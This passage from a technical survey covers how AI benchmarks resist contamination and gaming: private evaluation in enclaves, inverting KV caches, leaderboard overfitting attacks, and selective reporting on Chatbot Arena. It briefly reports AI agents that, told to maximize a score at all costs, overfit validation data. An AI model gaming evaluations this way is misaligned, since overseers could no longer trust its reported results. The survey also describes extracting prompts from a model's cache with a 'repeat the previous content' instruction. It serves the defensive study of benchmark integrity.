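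One of their two kinds of problem is satisfiability, as in the formula example. The other is the discrete logarithm, which asks what power a number must be raised to so that the result leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime. For instance, if the number is 3, the prime is 17 and the remainder is 13, the answer is 4, since 3⁴ = 81 = 4 × 17 + 13. Checking an answer is quick even when the numbers have hundreds of digits, but for well-chosen large primes there is no known practical way to find one on an ordinary computer.

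The proofs are zk-SNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that are quick to check. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a prover convinces an auditor that it knows a "witness" for a public statement without revealing the witness. For a formula, the statement is that some assignment satisfies every clause, and the witness is that assignment. The grading procedure becomes a circuit, a fixed series of arithmetic steps that takes the assignment as a secret input and outputs 1 if every clause is true. The developer proves that it knows an input that makes the circuit output 1, and anyone can check the proof without trusting a grader. Zhao and colleagues report that the test separated leading models by ability and that the proofs were practical to produce and check.

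Unlike hashes, these proofs give an attacker nothing to test guesses against. But anyone can test assignments on the published formula, so the answer stays secret only as long as the formula is hard to solve. Formulas small enough for a model to work through without running code are easy for an ordinary solver. For those, the proof helps prevent accidental contamination by keeping answers off the web, but a developer who wants training data can solve the problems itself.

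Another limitation is that the proofs show only that the developer knows a correct assignment, not that a language model found it. The assignment could have come from a satisfiability solver, a programmer, or the tester who planted it. The abstract of P4Bench mentions no proof that connects the answer to a particular model. A developer could add one by proving that the committed weights, given this problem, produced an output that passes the grader. That requires a proof of inference, with the overhead and limits described in the previous section.

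Copying is easier to prevent. If the statement doesn't name the developer, a rival might submit a published proof as its own. Naming the developer in the statement ties each proof to one developer.

### Hiding the questions from the developer

The methods so far leave the questions readable, at least to whoever runs the model. A developer who has the questions can pay experts to answer them and train on the results. Even the proofs of inference in Wang's NanoZK hide a prompt only from auditors, not from the company that runs the model. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of published evaluations, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by testing the models through services whose terms allowed training on the data.

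The TRUCE platform supports five arrangements for private tests. In the first, the tester sends the questions to the developer's servers and trusts the developer not to use them. In the second, the tester downloads an open model and outsiders trust the tester to run it properly. In the third, both sides hand their secrets to a third party.

The other two reduce the need for trust. One uses an enclave, a protected environment where the processor encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The other uses secure multiparty computation, in which two computers calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. Many such methods split each secret number into random-looking shares. To share the number 17, for example, one computer can hold a random number *r* and the other 17 − *r*, and neither share reveals anything alone. The computers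 can add shared numbers without communicating, but multiplying them usually requires exchanging messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications.

Rajore and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 2 7B on a test of 5,153 items:

| Arrangement | Time per item | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
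| Secure multiparty computation | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 gigabytes |

The enclave added about 1 percent to the running time, while multiparty computation took about 230 times as long and sent 39 gigabytes per item. At that rate the whole test takes about 18 hours, which Rajore and colleagues call tractable. But they timed inputs of only 100 tokens, and current models often write thousands of tokens before answering. The version of multiparty computation they used also assumes that both sides follow the agreed program, so it protects better against a curious developer than against a dishonest one.

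Enclaves therefore look like the practical choice, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of one with a company's proprietary model and another organization's private questions. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that disappears when the enclave shuts down. It also signs a hash of all the software it is running, using a permanent secret built in at the factory. Before sending anything, each side checks this signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the software it agreed to. The developer then sends in the weights, the tester sends in the questions, and only the agreed results come out.

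The signed hash is reassuring only if both sides know what the software does, but each may want to keep some of its code secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. The enclave guarantees that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside.

In the trial, the nonprofit AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only the much older GPT-2 and five rows of data. The paper doesn't report the models' scores, but it says legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

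Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trial fell short of the full design in ways that matter for trust. Gemini needed proprietary code that Google couldn't replace in time, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the software or restrict it to the approved list. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

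Enclaves are supposed to be safe because the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break them. In this trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions also ran the computers that hid them. AVERI knew about the missing inspection and accepted the arrangement. The trial shows that two organizations can work this way, but it gave the tester less protection than "double-blind" suggests. Using a different company's cloud and verification service would remove much of the problem.

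TRUCE and Double Blind Evals are best seen as complementary. TRUCE compares the overhead of several arrangements on public models and data, and Double Blind Evals deals with secret code and negotiations between real organizations. An enclave also makes commitments easier to enforce. As Rajore and colleagues point out, it takes little computation for the enclave to check the questions it receives against a published commitment, and it could check the weights in the same way.

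### Releasing a test in a model's internal representation

Al-Lawati and colleagues want to publish a test that models can answer but can't learn from. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each token at each layer, and stores them in a KV cache. The model needs only this cache and one more internal state for the last token to continue the text, but ordinary training starts from the tokens. They therefore propose publishing the cache and that last state instead of the question, along with the answer in plain text.

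They set three conditions: recovering the question should be impractical, the model should respond to the cache much as it would to the text, and it should be possible to translate the cache for use in other models. They offer these as goals for future research and report no experiments of their own on whether the method meets them. Other researchers' results suggest that it fails the first condition.

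Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that the text stays secret because internal representations lose information, as different texts can end up with similar ones. But *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models, different prompts almost surely produce different internal states, before and after training. Billions of comparisons across six models turned up no exceptions. In principle, each set of states therefore belongs to exactly one text, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the remaining difficulty is finding that text efficiently.

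It turns out not to be very difficult when the attacker has the states for every position. A model's state at one position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an attacker can recover the text from left to right:

1. Run the model on every possible first token and keep the one whose state matches the published state.
2. Add each possible second token to it and compare again.
3. Continue to the end of the text.

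An attacker who guesses one token at a time, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, needs at most 10 million comparisons to recover a question of 100 tokens. If the attacker had to guess the whole question at once, as with a hash, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰ possibilities. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered exact prompts by guessing token by token. They have no efficient method for an attacker who has only the final state, but the proposal publishes the cache for every token.

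In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar attack on KV caches themselves. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite this research but emphasize that the attack works poorly on models with newer types of attention, the mechanism that uses the keys and values. That limit applies to only one of the paper's attacks, which reverses the calculation algebraically. The token-by-token attack doesn't reverse the calculation, and Luo and colleagues say it can be applied to any layer. They also speed it up by trying the most likely tokens first.

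Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest withholding the weights of the model that produced the cache and letting a third party encode texts on request. But an attacker only needs to encode guesses, which this service would allow unless it strictly limited requests. They also suggest KV-Cloak, which Luo and colleagues developed to scramble a cache with secret matrices. It reduced Luo and colleagues' reconstructions to noise. KV-Cloak protects a company's own servers because the secret matrices never leave them. In a public test, everyone who runs the model would need the matrices or a model adapted to them, which recreates BrowseComp's problem with the public key.

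The first two conditions also conflict. If a model responds to the cache as it would to the text, someone can ask it to repeat the question. Luo and colleagues added an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the end of a captured cache and found that a model could reveal the main content of the prompt. Even a paraphrase obtained this way would be enough to contaminate later training data.

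A developer may be able to train on the benchmark without recovering the text. It can use the published cache to calculate how likely its model is to produce the published answer, then adjust the weights to make that answer more likely. This differs from ordinary training because the cache stays fixed while the weights change, and nobody seems to have tested how well it would work on such a benchmark. But the calculation uses only things that the proposal makes public, so the claim that the data would be "unlearnable" needs to be tested. Withholding the answers would make this kind of training harder, but it would again require a trusted grader.

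The evidence on translation is more encouraging but indirect. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance, and others in which researchers transferred small sets of trained adjustments between language models. These results suggest that different models represent information in related ways. They don't show that a model can answer a difficult question as well from a translated cache as from the text, especially when changing one number in the question would change the answer.

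Translation works best between models with similar designs, so models that resemble the one used to encode the test could score higher for that reason alone. Al-Lawati and colleagues recommend measuring this advantage by encoding existing public benchmarks and comparing each model's scores on the two versions. The format also suits only tests with a fixed question and a separate answer, which excludes most conversations and agent tasks, where the model's actions change what it sees next.

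## Repeated attempts and selective reporting

Even if a test's questions and answers stay secret, developers can learn a little about them from each score. A developer can submit a model, adjust it based on the score and submit it again. Fitting a model to the test in this way is known as adaptive overfitting. A developer can also submit many models without using this feedback and publish only the best result.

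### The best of a hundred equal models

Suppose 100 models each have a true accuracy of 50 percent and take a 500-item test. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. If the models' luck is independent, the highest of 100 scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The best model therefore looks about 5.6 points better than it is, and on a new test it would average 50 percent again. Quadrupling the test to 2,000 items only halves the inflation, and getting it below one point takes about 15,700 items.

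The effect is usually smaller on real leaderboards, because models differ in ability and tend to fail on the same items. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) estimates it by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2 percent, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. This inflation can occur without cheating, and keeping the questions private doesn't prevent it.

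### Learning the answers from the scores

A developer can do better than picking the highest score by combining what many scores reveal. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine learning competitions, where participants submit a list of answers and see how many are right. Suppose the hidden test has 500 yes-or-no questions:

1. The attacker submits 100 lists of random answers.
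2. About half of the lists score above 50 percent by luck. The attacker keeps those and discards the rest.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer among the lists it kept.

Each list that the attacker kept is right on only about 51.8 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of 50 such lists is right on about 60 percent. With 1,000 submissions, the final list is right on about 79 percent. The attacker has never seen a question, and the same voting method would score 50 percent on new ones. In general, the false gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*) for *k* submissions and *n* items, until the score nears its maximum.

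Ordinary research habits can have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated data with 10,000 attributes and labels chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50 percent accuracy on new data. They split the data into a training set and a holdout set (data set aside for checking), and kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both. A simple classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63 percent on the holdout set.

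### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout. The developer has a practice set, and the evaluator keeps a hidden set drawn from the same source. For each model, the evaluator compares the scores on the two sets, adding random noise to the comparison. If the scores are close, the evaluator reports the practice score, so the developer learns only that the hidden score is similar. If they differ by more than a threshold, the evaluator reports the hidden score with noise added. After a fixed number of these hidden-score reports, the evaluator stops answering.

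The noise prevents the answers from depending much on any single hidden item, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that this keeps every answer close to the true value with high probability. The guarantee holds even if the number of submissions grows exponentially with the number of hidden items *n*, as long as the number that overfit the practice set grows more slowly than *n*². In the coin-flip experiment, the method stopped the classifier from overfitting to the holdout set.

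Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which needs no practice set, stores the best score so far and reports a new score only if it beats that one by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Most random lists in the attack above would therefore reveal almost nothing. The score can rise by the margin only a limited number of times, so few sequences of feedback are possible, and the developer has little information to fit a model to. The error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), a bound that grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

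Such guarantees are loose for small tests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) analyzes a version that tells the developer only whether each model beat the best one so far. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the final score is within 4.7 points of the true score with 95 percent confidence. With 500 items, the same formula gives about 15 points. The Ladder did better than its worst-case guarantee when Blum and Hardt attacked it on a test with 4,000 labels. Its error stayed within what chance would produce, while the standard leaderboard's error grew rapidly.

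The Ladder also assumes that each participant has only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Similarly, an owner can escape an audit by registering commitments under several names.

A leaderboard that ranks models in many ways loses much of this protection, because a model that sets no overall record may still be best at some mix of tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks. They submitted random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each prompt, then combined the successful rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, in 49 percent of trials the final entry came first on the reused items but not on held-out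 ones. When it also revealed task scores for every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks, this rose to 95 percent. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, far more than a typical developer would make by hand.

### Hardness on the attacker's side

The Ladder gives accurate scores only for models that set a new best score, but an evaluator might want accurate scores for every submission. In theoretical work on this problem, the evaluator has *n* random records from a population, and an analyst asks what share of the population has some property. For an AI test, the records are test items, and the property might be that a certain model answers the item correctly.

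If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, they can answer exponentially many of them with simple averages over the *n* records. If each question may depend on earlier answers, simple averages are reliable for only about *n* questions. *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Smith and colleagues, 2015) shows that adding the right noise raises this limit to about *n*².

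Going much further is infeasible if one-way functions exist. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about *n*³ adaptively chosen questions. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about *n*², which matches what the noisy method achieves. Their analyst defeats any efficient evaluator as follows:

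1. The analyst creates a population of 2,000*n* records, each containing a serial number and its own secret encryption key. The evaluator receives *n* of them at random. The analyst knows every key, but not which records the evaluator has.
2. For each question, the analyst assigns every record a value of +1 or −1, encrypts each value with that record's key, and asks for the population average. The evaluator can read only the values of its own records, so its answers can depend only on those.
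3. The analyst chooses the values so that the answers gradually give away which records the evaluator has.
4. Whenever the analyst identifies a record, it sets that record's value to zero in all later questions. After about *n*² questions, the evaluator has almost no useful records left, and it can't keep answering accurately.

The third step uses a fingerprinting code. A film company could use such a code to mark each customer's copy differently and trace a pirated copy to someone who helped make it. Hardt and Ullman's code identifies one record at a time, with about *n*² questions for each, or *n*³ in total. Steinke and Ullman's version finds all the records in about *n*² questions. It works like a company that releases a television series and cuts off each pirate as soon as it identifies one. To do better, an evaluator would have to learn something from values it can't decrypt, which would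 break the encryption. The encryption is secure if one-way functions exist.

Under the same assumption that lets a tester create hard problems, an analyst can hide the meaning of its questions from the evaluator. But the theorems depend on demanding conditions. The data must be high-dimensional, meaning that the number of possible records grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Otherwise a large enough sample would represent the whole population. The analyst must also be adversarial and know the population better than the evaluator does. Finally, the limit applies to efficient methods. An evaluator with unlimited computation could answer far more questions, unless the records are very long (around *n*² bits).

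The Ladder avoids the limit because it doesn't score every submission. A tester with a generator can avoid the limit more directly. The tester knows the population, since the generator defines it, and can draw new items when needed instead of reusing the same *n*.

### Ordinary practice overfits less

Developers have reused popular tests for years with less overfitting than the theory allows. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes new test sets that researchers built for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11 to 14 percent on the new ImageNet set, mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones rather than because developers had overfitted.

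Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are usually simple to describe, which leaves little room for details that fit only one test. They had AI agents based on Claude develop models for eight datasets, then gave fresh agents a description of at most 32 tokens of the winning method. The fresh agents largely matched the original results. Agents told only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores.

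The results changed when the researchers gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result. Experience with cooperative researchers is therefore only weak evidence that validation scores will be reliable when a developer wants a high score and can automate the search for one.

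### New items for every attempt

If the tester draws a new seed for every submission, earlier scores give no information about the particular items in later tests. The majority-vote attack's accuracy then falls back to 50 percent, however many times the attacker submits. A developer can still use the scores to learn which kinds of training help on that generator.

A developer can still publish only its best result when each attempt uses new items, and the new items can inflate that result more than a fixed test would. If a developer submits one model 100 times to a fixed test, and the model always gives the same answers, it gets the same score each time. With new items for each attempt, the scores vary, and the best of the 100 is about 5.6 points too high on average. Similar variants of a model also share much of their sampling error on a fixed test but not on separate tests, so picking the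 best variant can inflate the score more when each variant gets new items.

The tester can remove this inflation by having the developer choose its best model and then scoring that model on another new set of items. The chosen model keeps its advantage if the variants really differ in ability, and otherwise its average falls back to 50 percent. This works only if the developer has to accept the second score, because trying again until it likes the result would bring the inflation back.

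### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena constantly gets new questions from its visitors. The site turns their votes into a rating on which a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57 percent of decided votes. Singh and colleagues, who identified the 27 private Meta variants, also found ten from Google between January and March 2025 and none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for images.

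In their simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the rating by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants. They also tested multiple submissions on the real site. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

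LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the size of the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and would shrink to zero as new votes arrive. It said that any provider may test multiple variants, and that helping developers find their best model is good. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap.

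The criticism of the simulation is fair, and 11 points is a plausible figure for that many votes. But private testing can still do harm when the intervals overlap, because a developer who publishes the best of many scores benefits from this noise. The intervals were roughly 20 points either way. If they are 95 percent intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would look about 20 points better than it is. New votes would eventually correct this, but probably after the launch announcements.

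Testing private variants also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues report that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts the variants collected from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. In a separate experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. The result still shows how a developer can train a model for a test whose questions are always new.

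LMArena has since changed some of its rules. In April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customized to please voters, LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it promised new policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site is now called Arena. Under its rules as of April 30, 2026, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. Once testing of a public model begins, the developer can't stop it or withhold the score.

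Developers may still test multiple unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw variants during testing. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. The current rules include neither measure, so readers can't see how many attempts preceded a published score.

### Registering attempts in advance

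That number determines how impressive a score is. The table covers models with a true accuracy of 50 percent on the 500-item test and assumes that their luck is independent. The last column gives the lead that the best model would exceed by chance only 5 percent of the time.

| Attempts | Average inflation of the best score | Lead needed to rule out luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 3.7 points |
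| 10 | 3.4 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 1,000 | 7.2 points | 8.7 points |

A score of 56 percent is good evidence of above-average ability if it came from the only attempt, but unremarkable if it is the best of 100. Readers who don't know the number of attempts can't tell which row applies.

They would also need to know how similar the attempts were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores correlate. Outsiders can't easily guess that correlation. In one family of models, it was 0.90 across all the items but 0.46 for the combined score used to rank the models, because a small math test produced most of the random variation in that score.

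Yang and Chen also tested 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it. They found that 391 lacked statistical support, even assuming each developer had made only one attempt. Claims like these need larger tests, and registration can't substitute for them. Registration matters for the few leads that look convincing until readers learn how many variants the developer tried.

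To register an attempt, a developer would commit to the model and name the test before the run. Each attempt would get a public number, and the evaluator would publish the score whatever it was, or list the attempt as withdrawn. Readers could then count the attempts and compare the best score with the others. The developer could also choose in advance which run counts, and that run's score would need no correction for the other attempts.

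The evaluator can enforce this by refusing to run unregistered models, provided it controls something the developer needs, such as the secret seed or a place on the leaderboard. A developer with a copy of the generator can still make a thousand private attempts. But if the registered run uses a new seed, only real improvement on that kind of problem carries over from those attempts, not luck. Selective reporting across different tests is harder to prevent. Unless the evaluators share a register, a developer could take 20 tests from 20 evaluators, follow every rule and advertise only the best result.

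## Where hardness assumptions fail against trained models

A hardness assumption rules out every fast method, but only as problems grow without limit. Real test items have a fixed size, so a test can be easy even if the assumption is true. The model taking it may have trained on millions of similar items or be able to run a solver.

### Hard problems with easy items

BeyondBench labels the ten tasks in its hard suite NP-complete. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. That doesn't make the benchmark's small items hard. Srivastava and colleagues describe formulas with three to eight variables and five to 20 clauses, so there are at most 256 assignments to check. The limit of 12 variables mentioned earlier comes from their detailed procedure. Many of the assignments are also correct, so with random three-variable clauses,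 a random guess passes about half the time on the smallest formulas and about 8 percent of the time with eight variables and 20 clauses.

Some tasks are wrongly labeled NP-complete. Matrix chain multiplication means finding the order of multiplying a row of matrices that takes the fewest operations. The benchmark's own program finds it with a textbook method whose running time grows as the cube of the number of matrices, so the task can't be NP-complete unless P equals NP. The Tower of Hanoi has long solutions but requires no search, because a simple rule gives every move. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens by the researchers' estimate. Most open models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. These results may show how well models keep track of a long procedure, but they are unrelated to NP-completeness.

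Larger items aren't always harder for models either. In cryptarithmetic puzzles, the solver replaces letters with digits to make a sum correct. GPT-OSS's accuracy on these rose from 78.0 to 90.4 percent as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words rule out more digits.

### Difficulty for solvers and for models

The difficulty of random formulas with three variables per clause depends on the ratio of clauses to variables, in a way researchers understand well. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) uses this ratio to divide these formulas into three regions. At low ratios, almost every formula is satisfiable and a solver soon finds a solution, while at high ratios almost none is satisfiable and a solver soon runs into contradictions. The hard region lies around a ratio of 4.267, where a random formula is as likely to be satisfiable as not. The earlier examples with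 40 and 300 variables both have a ratio of 4.25.

Models don't follow this pattern closely. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 such formulas. In one experiment, every formula had 75 variables and the ratio ranged from 3.5 to 5.5. A conventional solver had to make far more decisions near the threshold, but the decision counts the models reported did not peak there. Many models tended to call every formula satisfiable, which scores very well at low ratios because nearly every formula there is satisfiable.

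Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model classified both correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores about 25 percent. By this measure, the models had very limited ability on formulas with more than about 25 variables.

Complexity theory did predict the success of some models on problems with two variables per clause instead of three. A fast method exists for these problems, and several reasoning models, including GPT-5, classified most pairs of them correctly even with more than 50 variables.

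*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested more directly how difficulty for solvers relates to difficulty for models, using formulas that look similar but take a solver very different amounts of work. Each formula describes a network in which every link is a variable and every point requires either an odd or an even number of its links to be true. Each true link is counted at two points, so the counts across all points must add up to an even number. The generator makes an odd number of points require an odd count, which would make the total odd, so no assignment can satisfy the formula.

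A solver can prove this quickly on a ladder-shaped network, but the same kind of proof becomes exponentially long on an expander, a network in which every group of points has many links to the rest. The table gives the number of conflicts (dead ends that forced the solver Glucose to back up) and the percentage of formulas that three models classified correctly. The solver figures are medians for formulas with about 60 variables, and the models were tested on somewhat smaller formulas.

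| Type of formula | Solver conflicts | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, unsatisfiable | 5,550 | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder, unsatisfiable | 117 | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 43.5 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Random, satisfiable | – | 92 | 100 | 38 |

Two models did better on the ladders and one did much worse. Average accuracy across the three was 1.7 points higher on the ladders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The random unsatisfiable formulas were the easiest for the solver, yet Llama 4 got none of them right. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, a reasoning model used more tokens on the ladders than on the expanders, but the difference disappeared when the limit was 32,000.

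The study is clearly limited because its models were not the leading ones of 2026, worked without code, and only had to say whether a solution existed. But there is also a theoretical reason not to expect a close match. The proofs are exponentially long only for solvers that work by combining clauses. The schoolbook method for simultaneous equations finds the contradiction quickly, as with the odd-or-even clauses described earlier, so a formula can be hard for one kind of solver and easy for one that uses a different method.

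The pigeonhole formulas in the same study are an even better example of this. They state, for example, that eight pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only seven holes. As the number of variables rose from 12 to 56, Glucose's conflicts rose from 7 to 7,100, though a person who recognizes the problem can answer at once. Llama 3.3 classified all five sizes correctly in their standard form. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which doesn't change the logic, the model's accuracy fell to 6.7 percent. It had probably recognized the standard text. Llama 4 failed on nearly all the formulas in both forms, so Verma doesn't treat recognition as a general explanation.

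Solver running times and clause ratios are poor substitutes for measuring how hard a problem is for models. Planted formulas avoid one problem, because the tester can ask for the satisfying assignment and give no credit for answering only "satisfiable".

### Clues that the generator leaves

Some shortcuts come from the program that makes the items. In the 40-variable formula, the counting trick described earlier gets roughly 28 of the variables right. Someone who then tried assignments in order, starting with those closest to that guess, would reach the hidden assignment after about 9 billion tries, out of 1.1 trillion possible assignments. A model trained on many solved formulas from the same program could learn to make that first guess without being told the trick.

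The random forest that scored 87 percent on CLADDER's causal questions showed that the question generator leaves clues in its output. Clarke and colleagues also measured how quickly language models learn from that output. They chose four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters that had probably not seen CLADDER. Before training, the models scored between 52 and 64 percent on yes-or-no questions. After training on 2,000 questions with answers, all four scored above 80 percent, and after 16,000 they scored above 94 percent.

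The models improved at about the same rate regardless of size. If they had been learning to reason about causes, the largest would probably have improved faster, so this is some evidence that they were learning shallow patterns. The researchers also deleted single tokens from questions and tested GPT-5.2 on each version 100 times. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut the model's accuracy from 100 percent to about zero. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, the model scored 8 percent before any deletion.

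Inspection alone may not find such clues. An earlier study cited by Clarke and colleagues searched many reasoning benchmarks for revealing word patterns and concluded that CLADDER was among the least vulnerable. Training a small model on a few thousand items before release is a stronger check. If a 3-billion-parameter model improves from chance to over 80 percent, the tester should find out what it learned before publishing any scores.

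### Predicting weak random numbers

A generator also needs a way of turning its seed into a long series of random choices. One of the oldest methods is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the one before:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = (*a* *x*ₜ + *c*) mod *m*.

With *a* = 5, *c* = 3, *m* = 16 and a starting value of 7, the sequence begins 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12. This irregular-looking sequence alternates between odd and even numbers, and the remainders on division by four repeat the pattern 3, 2, 1, 0. The lowest binary digits always repeat this quickly when *m* is a power of two.

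Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on such sequences and tested them on new values of *a* and *c*. With *m* fixed, the models learned to predict the next number for *m* as large as 2³², about 4.3 billion. For *m* = 2,048, a single-layer network was enough. It learned to use the repeating digits, copying the low digits that had to match from 2, 4, 8 or more steps back and then working out the rest. Its accuracy therefore jumped each time the sequence length reached a power of two. When *m* was also new, the models needed at least three layers and succeeded only up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

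Permuted congruential generators hide these patterns by shifting, mixing and cutting off digits before outputting each number. NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses one by default. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained models of up to about 50 million parameters on as many as 5 billion numbers from small versions of these generators. The models predicted new sequences with over 90 percent accuracy after seeing about ½√*m* numbers, which is 128 for *m* = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for *m* = 2²², the largest size in the study.

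Another experiment used a simpler generator with *m* = 2¹⁶ that released only the top bit of each number. By the 256th bit, a model predicted the next one with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Published attacks on permuted generators require the attacker to know *m* and *a*, but these models were given neither.

The method has so far worked only on small generators. At *m* = 2²⁰ and above, models failed to learn within the training budget unless they had first learned a smaller case. NumPy's generator uses *m* = 2¹²⁸, so by the same formula a model would need to see about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers. But these generators were not designed to be secure, and anyone who reads a benchmark's public code can find *m* and *a*, so the conventional attacks are a more immediate concern.

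The Mersenne Twister, the default generator in Python's random module, is weaker still. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive complete outputs can calculate its whole internal state with simple algebra. Li and Zeng (2025) prove in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* that a 17-layer transformer can carry out the algorithm step by step. They also trained a model that reproduced the generator's output almost perfectly, but they tested it on its training sequences, which had at most 4,096 numbers, so the result shows recall and doesn't establish that the model could predict new sequences.

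Weak random numbers could expose the answers to a test as well as its later questions. The formula program picks the hidden assignment first and then the clauses. If it uses a linear congruential generator for both, the clauses reveal information about the later numbers. Someone who worked out one of those numbers could step back to the ones that set the assignment, because the sequence can be run backward as easily as forward. In the small example above, multiplying by 13 undoes multiplying by 5, so the number before 1 is 13 × (1 − 3) mod 16 = 6. None of these studies tried this on a benchmark.

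A cryptographic generator removes the problem. For example, the program can hash the seed with a counter and use *H*(*r*, 1), *H*(*r*, 2) and so on as its random numbers. By definition, no fast algorithm can predict a cryptographic generator's next bit noticeably better than a coin toss, even after seeing all the earlier ones. Like pseudorandom functions, such generators exist if one-way functions do. A transformer that learned to predict the output would have broken the underlying hash function or cipher. None of the experiments above tested a cryptographic generator, but decades of failed attacks by cryptographers are better evidence that the output is unpredictable than a few training runs would be.

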